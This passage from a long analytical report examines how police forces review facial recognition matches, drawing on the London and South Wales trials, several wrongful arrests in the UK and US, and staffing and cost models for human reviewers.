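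A course could raise officers' average knowledge and still do harm if it left some of them falsely confident. Suppose that before a course, 60 of 100 officers know that a match is not evidence. Of the other 40, 30 realise they are unsure and would ask someone, so ten would act on a mistaken belief. After the course, 75 officers know the rule, but only five of the other 25 realise they are unsure. The number who would act on a mistaken belief has doubled to 20, even though 15 more officers know the rule.

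This is a reason not to treat attendance as proof of knowledge, but only a weak reason to leave officers untrained, since a third of the surveyed users were already wrong or unsure about a rule that takes a minute to explain. An employer can find out which effect a course has by testing people before and after it and asking how sure they are of each answer. If confident wrong answers become more common, the course needs changing.

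The test should use realistic cases. An officer might see a blurred frame with three people in it and have to decide whether to search, or receive a high-scoring match and have to choose the next step. A single overall pass mark would not be enough. If the test has 20 two-choice questions, five on each part of digital literacy, and a pass mark of 16, someone who knows three parts perfectly and guesses on the fourth needs only one correct guess in five and passes 97% of the time. That person could be an investigator who understands scores, images and errors but believes that a match is enough for an arrest.

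Requiring four correct answers out of five on each part cuts this person's chance of passing to 19%. The stricter rule also fails some good candidates. Someone with a 90% chance of answering each question correctly would pass all four parts only 71% of the time. Letting people retake the parts they failed, with new questions, would help these candidates, but it would also give people who guess another chance. Adding more questions on the legal rule would make it harder to pass the most important part by guessing.

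Even a good test measures only what officers know. HMICFRS found that investigators did not always corroborate matches before acting on them. Some did not know they had to. Others may have known but been in a hurry, or been too sure of the match to see the need, and a course on the rules would do little to change that.

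## From a possible match to a stop or an arrest

If a reviewer lacks authority, police can stop the wrong person even after the reviewer has correctly rejected the match. Having authority means that the reviewer can reject a match without being penalised and that colleagues then leave the person alone. If the reviewer wrongly accepts a match, corroboration is the main remaining safeguard, because an investigator who looks for other evidence may find that the person was somewhere else.

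### Six live deployments in London

*Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service’s Trial* (Fussey and Murray, 2019) describes six early deployments of live facial recognition in Stratford, Soho and Romford between June 2018 and February 2019. Fussey, a sociologist, watched each one from start to finish, mostly in the control room where officers examined the alerts. The system raised 46 alerts. Three came before officers were in place to respond and one repeated an earlier match, which left 42 to analyse.

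| What happened | Number |
|---|---|
| Alerts analysed | 42 |
| Officers rejected the match | 16 |
| Officers tried to stop the person | 26 |
| Officers lost the person in the crowd | 4 |
| Officers stopped the person and checked their identity | 22 |
| The person was not the one on the watchlist | 14 |
| The person was the one on the watchlist | 8 |

The review helped somewhat, since 36% of the stops led to a confirmed match, compared with 19% of the alerts. But even if all 16 rejected alerts were wrong, officers accepted 14 of 30 false matches, or nearly half. Untrained volunteers in the experiment by Edakoth and colleagues accepted 21% of the hardest false matches, but they had clear photographs and unlimited time, so the comparison does not show that the officers were worse at comparing faces.

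Fussey and Murray attribute much of the problem to a "presumption to intervene". On the first two days, officers accepted all five alerts, and all five were wrong. Officers first rejected an alert partway through the third deployment, when the watchlist picture showed a much older woman than the one on camera. Over the last four deployments, they rejected 16 of 37 alerts.

Some of the presumption came from how officers shared the work. Officers in the control room sometimes radioed a description to colleagues on the street while still deciding whether the match was credible. This gave those colleagues a chance to find the person, but they attempted a stop every time, even when the control room concluded that the match was wrong. During the last deployment, officers also began intervening whenever those in the control room disagreed about a match.

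Senior staff told officers at briefings that an alert was never enough to establish identity, but one officer said at a briefing that the system was "100% effective" at spotting people on the watchlist.

The officers also had little time. In Stratford, the street team stood so close to the cameras that a matched person could walk past them within seconds. In Soho, the radio and tablets failed after one alert, so the officer reviewing it himself ran after the man. The match was false, and a later comparison of the two images showed differences he had missed.

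Even a correct match could lead to an unnecessary stop. Officers correctly identified eight people and arrested seven of them. The courts had already dealt with the eighth man's case, but the watchlist was out of date, which a reviewer could not have discovered by comparing faces.

### When one "yes" is enough

At the second Romford deployment, officers on the street carried phones that received the same alerts as the control room. The force intended these officers as a second check. They never overturned a decision to stop someone, but they frequently overturned decisions not to.

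On at least five occasions, the street officers themselves decided to intervene. In two of those cases they stopped wanted people, including one whose match the control room had rejected. The other three stops were mistakes. In one, five plainclothes officers surrounded a 14-year-old boy in school uniform and led him by the wrists into a side street. The control room rejected the match, but only after the officers had stopped him.

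The phones also showed possible matches below the threshold set for the control room, so the street officers had to assess weaker matches in less time.

A second reviewer can therefore make the process less accurate, depending on whose answer counts. If two people each accept a share $p$ of some kind of match, their errors are independent and either of them can decide, the share that leads to a stop is

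$$1-(1-p)^2$$

At the acceptance rates used earlier, this rule compares with the alternatives as follows.

| Rule | False matches leading to a stop | True matches leading to a stop |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 21% | 67% |
| Both must agree | 4% | 45% |
| Either can decide | 38% | 89% |

Letting either officer decide on a stop finds more wanted people, but it nearly doubles the share of false matches that end in a stop. A force that wants its second reviewer as a safeguard has to make the first reviewer's rejection binding. That may be hard to enforce, as more than one senior officer in London told the researchers that police culture made it difficult for senior ranks to tell uniformed officers how to act on the street.

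Fussey and Murray suggest distinguishing an instruction to watch someone from an instruction to stop them. Street officers could then keep a person in view while the control room finished reviewing the match, and would not stop the person if the control room rejected it.

### South Wales and later deployments

*'Assisted' Facial Recognition and the Reinvention of Suspicion and Discretion* (Fussey, Davies and Innes, 2021) compares the London trials with those of South Wales Police in 2017 and 2018. When officers disagreed about whether to intervene, those in London always intervened, while those in South Wales sometimes left the person alone.

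The first South Wales deployment, around the 2017 Champions League final, produced 2,632 alerts, and officers considered only 78 credible. Across the later events the researchers list, officers accepted 80 of 268 alerts, or 30%, compared with 62% in London. South Wales officers may have become more sceptical after seeing so many wrong alerts. One operator visibly lost trust in the system after several in a row. But the forces also used different watchlists and, for part of the trials, different thresholds. The researchers could not check how many of the Welsh decisions were right.

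Operators in South Wales were told to ignore the similarity score and look at the faces, but scores still seemed to influence them, and some read high ones aloud. In London, officers sometimes decided to stop someone partly because the score was high. Fussey and colleagues also suggest that boredom made officers more willing to act, since an alert was some relief after hours of watching a screen.

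Recent systems raise far fewer false alerts. In 2024–25 the Metropolitan Police counted 2,077 alerts, ten of them incorrect. Even if officers had stopped someone after all ten, they would have made fewer wrong stops in a year than the 14 made in six days of the earlier trials. According to Eurasia Review, the Home Office linked live facial recognition in London to 962 arrests in the year to September 2025.

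The presumption to intervene therefore does less harm than it did, but these totals don't show whether it has gone away. Officers who almost always see correct alerts get little practice at rejecting them, and may expect to have to justify a rejection. A force could find out whether the presumption persists by recording officers' decisions and what happened after each rejection.

### Alvi Choudhury's arrest

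After a retrospective search suggests a suspect, several more people may handle the case before an arrest. In the wrongful arrest of Alvi Choudhury in January 2026, there were at least four chances to notice the mistake.

Thames Valley Police were looking for a man who had committed a £3,000 burglary in Milton Keynes. A search of the Police National Database matched CCTV footage to a custody photograph of Choudhury. Officers compared the two images and decided he was the suspect. In *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*, by Wilding and Booth, Choudhury says the man in the footage looked about 18 and had lighter skin, a bigger nose and no beard. Choudhury was 26 and had a beard. The custody photograph was more than four years old, so officers also had to consider how he might have changed.

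Police had another chance to catch the mistake before anyone asked for an arrest. Choudhury lived in Southampton, more than 100 miles from the burglary, and had no convictions. Police had his photograph only because they had wrongly arrested him in 2021, after someone attacked him on a night out. His solicitor argues in *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested* (Gould, 2026) that officers should have treated these facts as warning signs. They didn't prove that Choudhury was innocent, since burglars can travel and many have no record, but the distance was an obvious reason to ask where he had been on the day of the burglary.

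Thames Valley then asked Hampshire police to make the arrest. When officers came to Choudhury's door, he offered evidence of work meetings in Southampton on the day of the burglary, but they arrested him anyway. He says officers at the station laughed when he asked whether the suspect looked anything like him. If they did, they may have seen the mistake and felt unable to reverse another force's decision.

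Thames Valley officers arrived to interview him and, according to Choudhury, said they had known he was not the suspect once they compared the footage with his picture. Police released him at 2am, after nearly ten hours in custody. Making the same comparison before the arrest might have spared him both the arrest and the detention.

Thames Valley Police apologised for the distress but denied that the arrest was unlawful. A spokesperson said the arrest was based on the investigating officers' "own visual assessment" after the match and was not influenced by racial profiling. In reply to Choudhury's complaint, the force had conceded that the arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology". Both explanations could be true, as the software may have matched him partly because it makes more errors with Asian faces, and the officers may then have agreed that the faces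 looked alike.

But in its answer, the force described only a second look at the same face and mentioned no evidence connecting Choudhury to the burglary. An officer told him there was no need to raise his case for wider learning because the use of facial recognition was already under strategic review. His claim against Thames Valley alleges false imprisonment and breaches of data protection, human rights and equality law, according to Doughty Street Chambers' *Automated facial recognition software*.

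### Kimberlee Williams's arrest

In December 2019, a woman used forged cheques to withdraw about $17,000 from a bank in Potomac, Maryland. Police charged Kimberlee Williams, who lived in Oklahoma and says she had never been to Maryland. In June 2021, security staff at an army base in Oklahoma found the Maryland warrant when they checked her ID. She spent six months in jail before prosecutors in three counties dropped their charges.

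The account below comes from a letter by her lawyers at the ACLU (2026), an American civil liberties group, and a Washington Post investigation republished in The Daily Record as *‘That wasn’t me’* (2026).

| Step | Check | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| The bank's investigator posted pictures of the suspect on CrimeDex, a network for police and corporate investigators. An unknown user suggested Williams after a facial recognition search. | The investigator compared her arrest photographs with the bank's pictures. | He accepted a lookalike. His memo did not explain who ran the search or how many other candidates it returned. |
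| He gave her name to Montgomery County police in March 2020. | A detective wondered how the bank had identified her and planned "a separate verification". | The ACLU found no sign that anyone carried it out. |
| He gave her name to police in two more counties. | Detectives there could have asked how he knew. | He had told them only that the woman "was recognized" as Williams. |
| A Montgomery County detective applied for charges. | He compared the photographs himself and noted an earlier arrest over bad cheques. | He did not establish where she had been at the time. |
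| A court official reviewed the application. | The official had to decide whether there was probable cause. | The application did not mention facial recognition. |
| Police interviewed Williams in July 2021. | She offered to take a polygraph test and said relatives could confirm where she had been. | An officer told her that it was "very obvious" she was the woman in the pictures. |

The detective who planned a separate verification had spotted the weakness in the case more than a year before the arrest. His doubt made no difference, apparently because nobody was responsible for resolving it before the application went to court. The court official had the authority to refuse the charges but lacked the information that would have given them a reason to do so.

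Three police departments charged Williams, but all of them relied on the same bank investigator, so the charges were not separate confirmations. Each department also compared photographs of the same two women. Gary Wells, a psychologist who studies eyewitness identification, saw clear differences in the women's noses, eyes and moles, and called the decision to treat Williams as the suspect an "egregious" misjudgement.

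Two of the departments cited Williams's convictions for writing bad cheques. But if the unknown user searched a database of arrest photographs, everyone in it had an arrest record. Hers was more relevant than most because it involved similar offences. However, it did not place her in Maryland, and it showed that she worked in Oklahoma. Her Facebook posts placed her there in December 2019, and bank and phone records could probably have confirmed it.

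The only department that responded to the Post said it independently corroborates outside tips before applying for charges. The charging documents and incident reports do not mention any enquiries into her whereabouts.

In April 2026, the ACLU of Maryland described Williams as the fourteenth person publicly known to have been wrongfully arrested in the United States because police relied on a false match. The real total may well be higher. Williams did not learn for years that facial recognition had played a part, and the Post found that police often use it without telling defendants or their lawyers.

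### Robert Williams and the line-up

After a facial recognition search led Detroit police to Robert Williams, they put his photograph in a six-picture line-up. A witness chose him, and police arrested him in 2020.

This was not independent evidence, because the search had supplied the suspect. The software chooses its candidate for close resemblance, while the other five pictures in such a line-up may resemble the suspect only in general ways. An honest witness who expects to see the offender is therefore likely to pick the software's candidate. A federal court in Michigan made the same point in 2025 in the case of Porcha Woodruff. Detroit police had arrested her in 2023, when she was eight months pregnant, after a false match and a similar line-up.

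Even a witness who knows the suspect may not provide independent confirmation. In 2022, transit police in Maryland asked Alonzo Sawyer's probation officer to confirm a search result. They asked him about Sawyer, whom the software had already suggested, instead of asking whether he recognised the man in the footage. People are usually good at recognising someone they know, but the probation officer wrongly agreed that it was Sawyer. He withdrew the identification too late to prevent the arrest.

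### What counts as corroboration

Under Bayes' rule, the value of corroborating evidence, like that of a similarity score, depends on how much more likely the evidence would be if the suspect were guilty than if they were innocent.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that the software has found the right person before an investigator compares the photographs. The volunteers accepted the right person 67% of the time and a lookalike 21% of the time. An investigator with the same rates would be 3.2 times as likely to say "yes" to the right person as to a lookalike, so a "yes" would raise the chance from 50% to 76%. If every "yes" led to an arrest, nearly one arrest in four would be of the wrong person.

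If a second detective makes exactly the same mistakes, another "yes" leaves the chance at 76%. Finding phone records that would be 100 times as likely if the suspect had committed the crime as if they had not would raise it to 99.7%. Reliable records placing the suspect in another state would reduce it to almost zero.

Eurasia Review proposes a test: remove the name the algorithm suggested and ask what reliable evidence still connects the person to the crime. Without the algorithm's suggestion, the charging documents against Kimberlee Williams would have contained little beyond her record. The police have not publicly pointed to any such evidence against Choudhury.

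The test works best if investigators also look for evidence that would clear the suspect. Michael King, an engineer who studies facial recognition, told the Post that officers had an essential duty to do so. An investigator who looks only for supporting evidence can usually find something, such as an old conviction.

### The Detroit settlement

Since 2019, Detroit police have had a policy that limits facial recognition searches to suspected violent crimes and home invasions and bars arrests based solely on a match. A detective could get around the second restriction by also citing a witness who had picked the lookalike the software had found from a line-up.

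Robert Williams's lawsuit led to stricter rules. Under the 2024 settlement, police may not hold a line-up based only on a facial recognition lead. They also may not seek an arrest warrant based only on a lead and the line-up identification that followed from it. These restrictions add to the requirement for independent evidence and a supervisor's review.

Some laws, such as one Maryland passed in 2024, bar police from using facial recognition as the sole basis for an arrest. Under such a law, a detective might still argue that comparing the photographs himself provided a second basis, as it appeared to in Kimberlee Williams's case. Detroit's rules address this weakness by requiring evidence that the search did not produce.

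The supervisor's review is useful only if the file shows where each piece of evidence came from. If it records only that a witness identified the suspect, the supervisor could easily approve it without realising that the software had supplied the suspect's picture.

### Two readings of the fall in searches

Detroit's use of facial recognition has fallen steeply, according to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*.

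| Year | Searches |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 136 |
| 2023 | 100 |
| 2024 | 28 |
| 2025 | 9 |

A favourable interpretation is that the stricter rules have stopped detectives from running unnecessary searches. The 2025 searches mostly concerned murders, serious assaults and robberies. Victoria Camille, a member of the city's police oversight board, welcomed the low number and wanted the police to keep the technology as a last resort. Running fewer searches reduces the risk of arresting a lookalike and gives officers more time to corroborate each result.

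The less favourable reading is that the rules, or the fear of another lawsuit, have discouraged searches that would have helped solve serious crimes. Police ran nine searches in 2025, 91 fewer than in 2023, and only one produced a lead. At that rate, another 91 searches would have produced about ten leads, or about two at the 2% success rate that Police Scotland recorded. Neither estimate is reliable, because one lead in nine searches is compatible with a long-run success rate from below 1% to nearly 50%.

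The settlement also cannot explain the whole fall in searches, because they had already dropped by about a quarter between 2021 and 2023, before the new rules came in 2024. Cost may have played some part, as Detroit has spent nothing on its own facial recognition since 2022, although it can use the Michigan State Police's system.

To choose between the readings, the city would need to know how many crimes went unsolved because detectives did not search, and how many of the earlier searches led to a correct arrest. The low number of searches does not show that they are done carefully. All nine searches in 2025 concerned Black men, so any errors would again affect Black people, as all three of Detroit's known wrongful arrests did.

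### Searches by phone

An officer who searches with a phone app can act on the result without a colleague's agreement.

In early 2026, London's mayor announced a six-month pilot in which 100 Metropolitan Police officers would use a facial recognition app during stops, according to Biometric Update's *London testing facial recognition app for police as another false match surfaces*. The force said it would delete a person's biometric data immediately if the search found no match. South Wales officers have used such an app since 2024, and US immigration agents have one called Mobile Fortify.

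The mayor argued that officers would no longer have to arrest people and take them to a station just to find out who they were. This benefits someone who has no identity document and would otherwise lose several hours. Unlike a retrospective reviewer, the officer can also take a better photograph and ask the person questions.

An officer usually has some suspicion before photographing someone, and a match may seem to confirm it. At one Romford deployment, an officer became suspicious of someone who appeared to hide their face from the cameras. A search on the officer's handheld device correctly matched the person to an entry for a serious offence. Officers also photographed a man who had avoided the cameras. They found no match, but fined him £90 for a public order offence after an argument.

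A false match could make such an encounter worse, because the officer would have to reverse their own judgement in front of the person. The closest evidence on how well officers compare a face with a photograph is the test in which passport officers accepted 14% of photographs that showed someone other than the person in front of them. Those officers were not checking a match suggested by an algorithm.

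Delhi Police reportedly treat a similarity score of 80% as a positive result. An officer who followed that rule on a phone would not even have to compare the faces, yet the same score may mean quite different things on different systems.

A force could restore some independence by requiring the officer to send both images to a colleague who has not met the person and does not know why they were stopped. If the colleague rejected the match, the officer would have to accept that decision, or the force would repeat the problem that Fussey and Murray saw in Romford. For confirming identity alone, a fingerprint check is better than another look at the face, because its errors have little to do with whether two people look alike. London officers carried mobile fingerprint scanners during the early trials. However, if a matched person refused to use one, officers could arrest them and take them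 to a station, so a false match could still lead to the arrest of someone who had only refused to prove their identity.

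## How many reviewers are needed and what they cost

A police force that wants someone other than the arresting officer to check each match has to employ that person. For retrospective searches, the number of full-time equivalents it needs is

$$F=\frac{S\,k\,t}{60\,H}$$

where $S$ is the number of searches a year, $k$ is the number of reviewers per search, $t$ is the minutes each reviewer spends, and $H$ is the hours a year that a full-time employee can spend reviewing.

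### Staffing the UK's retrospective searches

UK law enforcement bodies make more than 300,000 retrospective searches a year. According to *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face comparison software, the police inspectorate counted 291,341 in the year to March 2026. Using the lower figure would reduce the estimates below by about 3%.

The table is based on assumed review times. It also uses assumed figures of 1,500 reviewing hours a year for each employee, or 200 days of seven and a half hours, and £60,000 a year for each full-time equivalent, including pension, tax, equipment and office space.

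| Time per review | One reviewer per search | Two reviewers per search |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 33 staff, £2 million a year | 67 staff, £4 million a year |
| 30 minutes | 100 staff, £6 million a year | 200 staff, £12 million a year |

At these rates an hour of reviewing costs £40, so a ten-minute review costs about £7 and a half-hour review £20. If a reviewer cost £80,000 instead, these costs would rise by a third.

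Police chiefs seem to assume that officers have more working hours available than the table does. According to New Statesman, their national council claims that AI could do six million hours of work a year, equivalent to 3,000 officers. That is 2,000 hours per officer, which on a 40-hour week leaves two weeks a year for holidays, illness and training combined. Using 2,000 hours would cut the staff numbers in the table by a quarter, but few employers could run a unit that way.

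Not every search needs a full review. According to CaraComp, the inspectorate found that 74% of searches returned at least one possible match. If the other 26% took no time, ten-minute reviews would need about 25 staff instead of 33. But those searches do take time, because an operator still has to judge the image, choose the right face and record the search.

The cost of a second reviewer depends on how many matches the first one accepts. In searches of the Police National Database, the investigator receives only the matches that the database user has confirmed, according to the government's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the database's algorithm. The share of searches that reach this stage varies widely. Only 57 of Police Scotland's 3,813 searches of the database (1.5%) produced a match or lead, according to the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint Assurance Review of the use of retrospective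 facial search technologies* (2025). In New York, police identified 2,510 possible matches from 9,850 requests (25%) in 2019, according to Atlas of Surveillance's *New York Police Department*.

If each review took ten minutes, having a second person check every search would require 33 extra full-time equivalent staff across the UK. Having them check only accepted matches would require about half a full-time equivalent at the Scottish rate of accepted matches, or eight or nine at the New York rate. An organisation that cannot afford two reviewers for every search can therefore afford a second check on the matches that might lead to an arrest.

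The number of searches has also risen by at least 15% since 2024, when POST counted 252,798. Some of this growth is probably because searches are cheap. The College of Policing describes a Metropolitan Police scheme that combines retrospective searches with CCTV and local intelligence to find repeat offenders in crime hotspots, because officers do not routinely have the capacity to go through footage for intelligence. Such schemes save officers from watching footage but give reviewers more faces to compare.

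### How long a review takes

Most claims about speed concern the search, not the review. The government's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* cites a South Wales Police study in which identifications took around fourteen days without retrospective facial recognition and typically minutes with it. Those figures measure how long an investigator waits for a name, not how long anyone spends looking at faces. Someone still has to compare the search results by eye, although the inspector Kathryn Stone said when HMICFRS published its inspection that officers "no longer need to compare images manually" and can get results in seconds. The software spares them from searching through albums of custody photographs.

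The experiments and workplaces described earlier give a rough idea of how long a review takes. The last column shows how many staff the UK would need to check 300,000 searches at each pace.

| Who | Time taken | Staff needed |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers judging clear pairs | About 50 seconds per pair | 3 |
| Super-recognisers on a proficiency test | 3.3 minutes per pair | 11 |
| Australian passport staff checking 60 lists a day | At most 7.5 minutes per list | 25 |
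| Facial examiners on the same proficiency test | 26 minutes per pair | 87 |

These comparisons are rough because they apply results from tests on pairs of photographs to police staff reviewing candidate lists. Ten minutes seems a reasonable allowance for a skilled reviewer to complete an ordinary search, including the paperwork. An examiner would need closer to thirty minutes to compare one pair and document the result.

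Existing workloads can be a poor guide to how many reviewers are needed. In the test described earlier, passport staff did slightly worse than if they had rejected every list. An employer that measured how long its current reviewers take and hired enough people to continue at that pace could be paying for a check that adds very little.

### Threshold and list length

A reviewer with twenty candidates to examine needs longer than one with two. If preparing and recording a search takes $t_0$ minutes and each candidate takes $t_c$, then

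$$t=t_0+n\,t_c,\qquad n\approx Nq$$

where $n$ is the number of candidates, $N$ is the size of the database and $q$ is the chance that the software reports a false match in a single comparison. The approximation ignores the correct candidate, if there is one.

The Police National Database now has about 19 million searchable custody images, according to the *Summary*. The examples below assume five minutes for preparation and record-keeping, and 30 seconds per candidate.

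| Chance of a false match per comparison | Database | False candidates per search | Time per search | Staff for 300,000 searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 19 million | 1.9 | 6 minutes | 20 |
| 1 in 10 million | 38 million | 3.8 | 7 minutes | 23 |
| 1 in 1 million | 19 million | 19 | 14.5 minutes | 48 |
| 1 in 1 million | 38 million | 38 | 24 minutes | 80 |

Doubling the database adds 32 staff when the threshold is lenient, but hardly matters when it is strict and preparation takes up most of the time. Many systems avoid the extra staffing by limiting the list to a fixed number of faces, but the right person may then fall just outside it. In the Detroit search that led to Robert Williams's arrest, one algorithm returned 243 candidates. Looking at each for 30 seconds would have taken about two hours.

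For live facial recognition, the expected number of false alerts is the number of faces scanned multiplied by $Nq$, so doubling the watchlist doubles the false alerts. The Western Australian trial had nine false alerts with a watchlist of about 4,000. A list ten times as long, at the same threshold, might have produced about 90. Checking them at 20 seconds each would take only half an hour over the whole trial, so the harm would come from stopping more of the wrong people.

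### The threshold that went up and came down

Police chiefs raised the Police National Database's threshold and lowered it again in November 2024. They raised it because the National Physical Laboratory had found that the algorithm returned more false positives for some demographic groups at the original setting. They lowered it after what Biometric Update called "operational feedback from police".

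The forces' complaint was valid, because a higher threshold loses some suspects. The *Summary* says that at the operational setting, the algorithm returns the right person in over 99% of searches if that person is in the database. But lowering the threshold also gave reviewers more wrong faces to reject, and more of those faces belonged to people from the groups the laboratory had identified. Big Brother Watch objects that police still use the algorithm at "biased settings".

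In responding to the bias, police relied heavily on the people checking the results. According to the *Summary*, police reissued training and guidance to remind users of the existing manual safeguards. The *Summary* mentions no extra reviewers or extra time per search. HMICFRS later could not establish with certainty whether the bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests.

Extra reviewers would not have cost much. If a lower threshold increased the share of searches that return someone by ten percentage points, reviewers would have another 30,000 lists to check each year. At ten minutes per list, the work would take the equivalent of 3.3 full-time reviewers and cost about £200,000. At half an hour per list, it would cost £600,000. The cost of review is therefore a weak argument for either threshold. Police chiefs had to weigh missing suspects against suspecting the wrong people, and the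 right choice depends on how many of the extra wrong faces reviewers can catch.

The planned replacement algorithm may make choosing a threshold easier, but police will still have to set one, and a reviewer's workload will still depend on it.

### Tired reviewers and rare errors

The formula treats all of a day's reviews as equal, but in the experiments mentioned earlier, people became less accurate at spotting mismatches as a long session went on and when they were under time pressure. A force might therefore want to limit how long each person compares faces.

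If the force limits reviewers to four hours of comparisons a day, each has 800 hours a year for them instead of 1,500, and the 50,000 hours of ten-minute reviews need about 63 people instead of 33. The extra cost may be small if those people spend the rest of the day on other useful work, such as looking for corroboration or preparing images. But the force has to select and train nearly twice as many people, and it may not have that many who are good at the task.

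For officers checking live alerts, boredom is a bigger problem than the number of alerts. In 2024–25, ten of the Metropolitan Police's alerts were incorrect, or one in every 208. An officer who checked ten alerts per shift would see an incorrect one about every 21 shifts, and people tend to miss what they rarely see. Hiring more officers makes this worse because each officer sees fewer errors. Shorter turns at the screen could reduce tiredness, but they don't make errors more common.

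Retrospective reviewers rarely see a correct match. At Police Scotland, one database search in 67 produces a match or lead. At that rate, a specialist who handled 45 searches a day would find one about every day and a half. An officer who ran one search a week would wait more than a year, and by then might be tempted to see a resemblance that isn't there. The specialist also gets more chances to learn from the outcome, if investigators report back whether the person was the right one.

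### Staff for live deployments

Live facial recognition needs officers whether or not the system raises an alert, so its staffing depends on hours of coverage:

$$F_{\text{live}}=\frac{D\,h\,m}{H}$$

Here $D$ is the number of deployments a year, $h$ is the length of each in hours, and $m$ is the number of people on duty.

Daragh Murray, who co-wrote the report on the early London trials, told New Statesman that one deployment takes around 15 officers. The consultancy Leapwise Advisory counted 463 deployments in England and Wales between the start of 2024 and 26 September 2025 (Jacques, 2025, *Report calls for national police LFR coordination capability*). If each lasted eight hours and needed 15 officers, they took the equivalent of 21 full-time officers.

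The government plans to increase the number of live facial recognition vans from ten to 50, according to The Conversation. If each van went out once a week, the deployments would need 208 full-time equivalent staff, costing £12.5 million a year at the assumed rate. If each went out three times a week, they would need more than 600.

Most of those officers would be there to find and stop people. If one officer checks the screen at each deployment, 50 vans going out weekly would need the equivalent of 14 full-time reviewers. Adding a second person to take turns with the first would raise this to 28 and cost about £830,000 a year. One more person is a small addition to a deployment that already occupies 15.

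The review itself takes hardly any time. The Western Australian system raised 292 alerts in five months, according to Biometric Update's *Western Australia live facial recognition trial results*. At 20 seconds each, checking all of them would take a little over an hour and a half. A force could give the officer at the screen other tasks between alerts, but the officer might then respond late, when the person is already walking away.

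Permanent cameras change the calculation. To keep one post staffed around the clock, a force needs

$$\frac{24\times365}{1{,}500}=5.8$$

full-time equivalents, which would cost about £350,000 a year. One remote reviewer could cover several sites if alerts are rare. But each site still needs officers near enough to reach the person, and they are the larger expense.

A live facial recognition trial by London's rail police cost £320,000 and scanned more than 500,000 faces, but it led directly to no arrests and produced one false match, as Liang (2026) reported in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*. At £40 an hour, the same sum would pay for 48,000 ten-minute reviews of retrospective searches, about a sixth of the UK's annual total. One trial is not enough to judge the technology, and other deployments have led to many arrests, but a force with a fixed budget might protect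 more people from wrongful arrest by spending the money on reviewing the searches it already makes.

### How the numbers look in real police forces

Few forces make enough searches to occupy a large team. The British figures below, which the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner obtained from the Home Office, are for searches of the Police National Database in 2023–24. The New York figure comes from Biometric Update's *NYPD facial recognition oversight gaps exposed after 26,000 searches*.

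| Police force | Searches a year | Staff at 10 minutes | Staff at 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Police | 31,078 | 3.5 | 10.4 |
| Greater Manchester Police | 5,290 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Police Scotland | 3,813 | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| South Wales Police | 1,727 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| New York Police Department, 2025 | About 26,000 | 2.9 | 8.7 |

These figures are calculated staffing needs, not actual team sizes, and they allow for only one reviewer per search. The search counts can also leave out searches on a force's own system, which is the system Metropolitan Police staff try first.

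New York's rules require its Facial Identification Section to get a second review from a peer and a supervisor's approval before it sends a candidate to an investigator. Suppose the first review takes ten minutes, a quarter of searches produce a candidate as in 2019, the peer review takes another ten minutes and the supervisor takes five. The section's 26,000 searches would then need four full-time equivalents. If everything took three times as long, they would need 12. The department employs tens of thousands of officers, so it could probably staff the section at either level without much difficulty.

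Even so, about a third of the searches that the Intelligence Division, a different part of the department, recorded in 2024 and 2025 were marked as having no supervisory review. The city's watchdog pointed to ambiguity in the written rules. Units also failed to document peer reviews. A staff shortage could have contributed, but hiring more people would not clarify the rules or supply the missing records.

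Thames Valley Police had a similar problem in the case of Alvi Choudhury. The force has around 40 trained super-recognisers, according to Mike Neville, who trains them, and nobody consulted them before the arrest. They presumably have other jobs, but if they worked only on reviews, those 40 people could give every retrospective search in the UK a 12-minute review. Thames Valley needed a rule that sent the images to someone good at comparing faces, and could have got a second opinion on one burglary suspect without hiring anyone.

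According to figures Neville obtained, software made 2,126 of the Metropolitan Police's 10,431 identifications in 2024–25 and people made the other 8,305. If the figures are right, a force that moved those people to checking software results could lose more identifications than it gained. But Neville is an advocate of human specialists, and the figures don't include the hours each method took, which are needed to calculate which one identifies more suspects for the same money.

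### What the government is buying

The UK government has promised £26 million for a national facial recognition system and £11.6 million for live facial recognition, according to The Conversation. New Statesman reports a further £115 million for Police.AI, a centre that will introduce AI tools across all 43 forces in England and Wales. Neither article gives the share of this money for training or human review, though the detailed budgets may.

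| Purchase | Cost | Years of 33 reviewers | Years of 200 reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| National facial recognition system | £26 million | 13 | 2.2 |
| Live facial recognition | £11.6 million | 5.8 | 1.0 |
| Police.AI | £115 million | 58 | 9.6 |

A force buys software to last several years but pays reviewers every year, so the totals are not direct alternatives. Police.AI also covers far more than facial recognition. The table does show how much the cost of review depends on the standard of review. Ten minutes from one person costs little compared with the national system, but half an hour from each of two people would cost more than the system within three years.

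Two half-hour reviews of every search, the more time-consuming option, would take 300,000 hours a year, or 5% of the six million hours that police chiefs estimate AI will free. That estimate may be far too optimistic, but even if AI saved only a tenth of that time, the reviews would take up just half of the saving. A police chief who uses the estimate to justify buying AI cannot easily argue that there is no time to check its results.

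Some of the supporting work requires few staff nationally. British forces have to audit 1% of their search records, LBC reported. For 300,000 searches a year, that is 3,000 records, which would occupy one full-time auditor at half an hour per record. Divided among 43 forces, the work comes to about five days a year each, which busy staff can easily postpone.

### Small forces and shared bureaux

Several British forces make fewer than 1,000 retrospective searches a year, while two made more than 25,000 each in the year to March 2026. At ten minutes per search, 1,000 searches take 167 hours, or about a ninth of one employee's year. That is too little work for a full-time specialist, so a small force usually gives it to people who do it occasionally.

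Sharing reviews among all database users gives each of them little practice. The 779 people who answered the Home Office survey made up 13% of eligible users, which implies about 6,000 users. If they shared 300,000 searches a year equally, each would make 50 and spend about eight hours reviewing the results, at ten minutes per search. Giving every user a 24-hour course, the length of the FBI's, would take 144,000 hours, nearly three times as long as all the reviews take in a year. Giving 63 specialists the same amount of training would take about 1,500 hours.

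A bureau that serves several forces also copes better with uneven demand. If 300,000 requests arrived evenly through the day and night, an average of $R=5.7$ reviewers would be busy at any time. A common rule of thumb for staffing call centres adds a margin of about the square root of the average load:

$$P\approx R+\sqrt{R}$$

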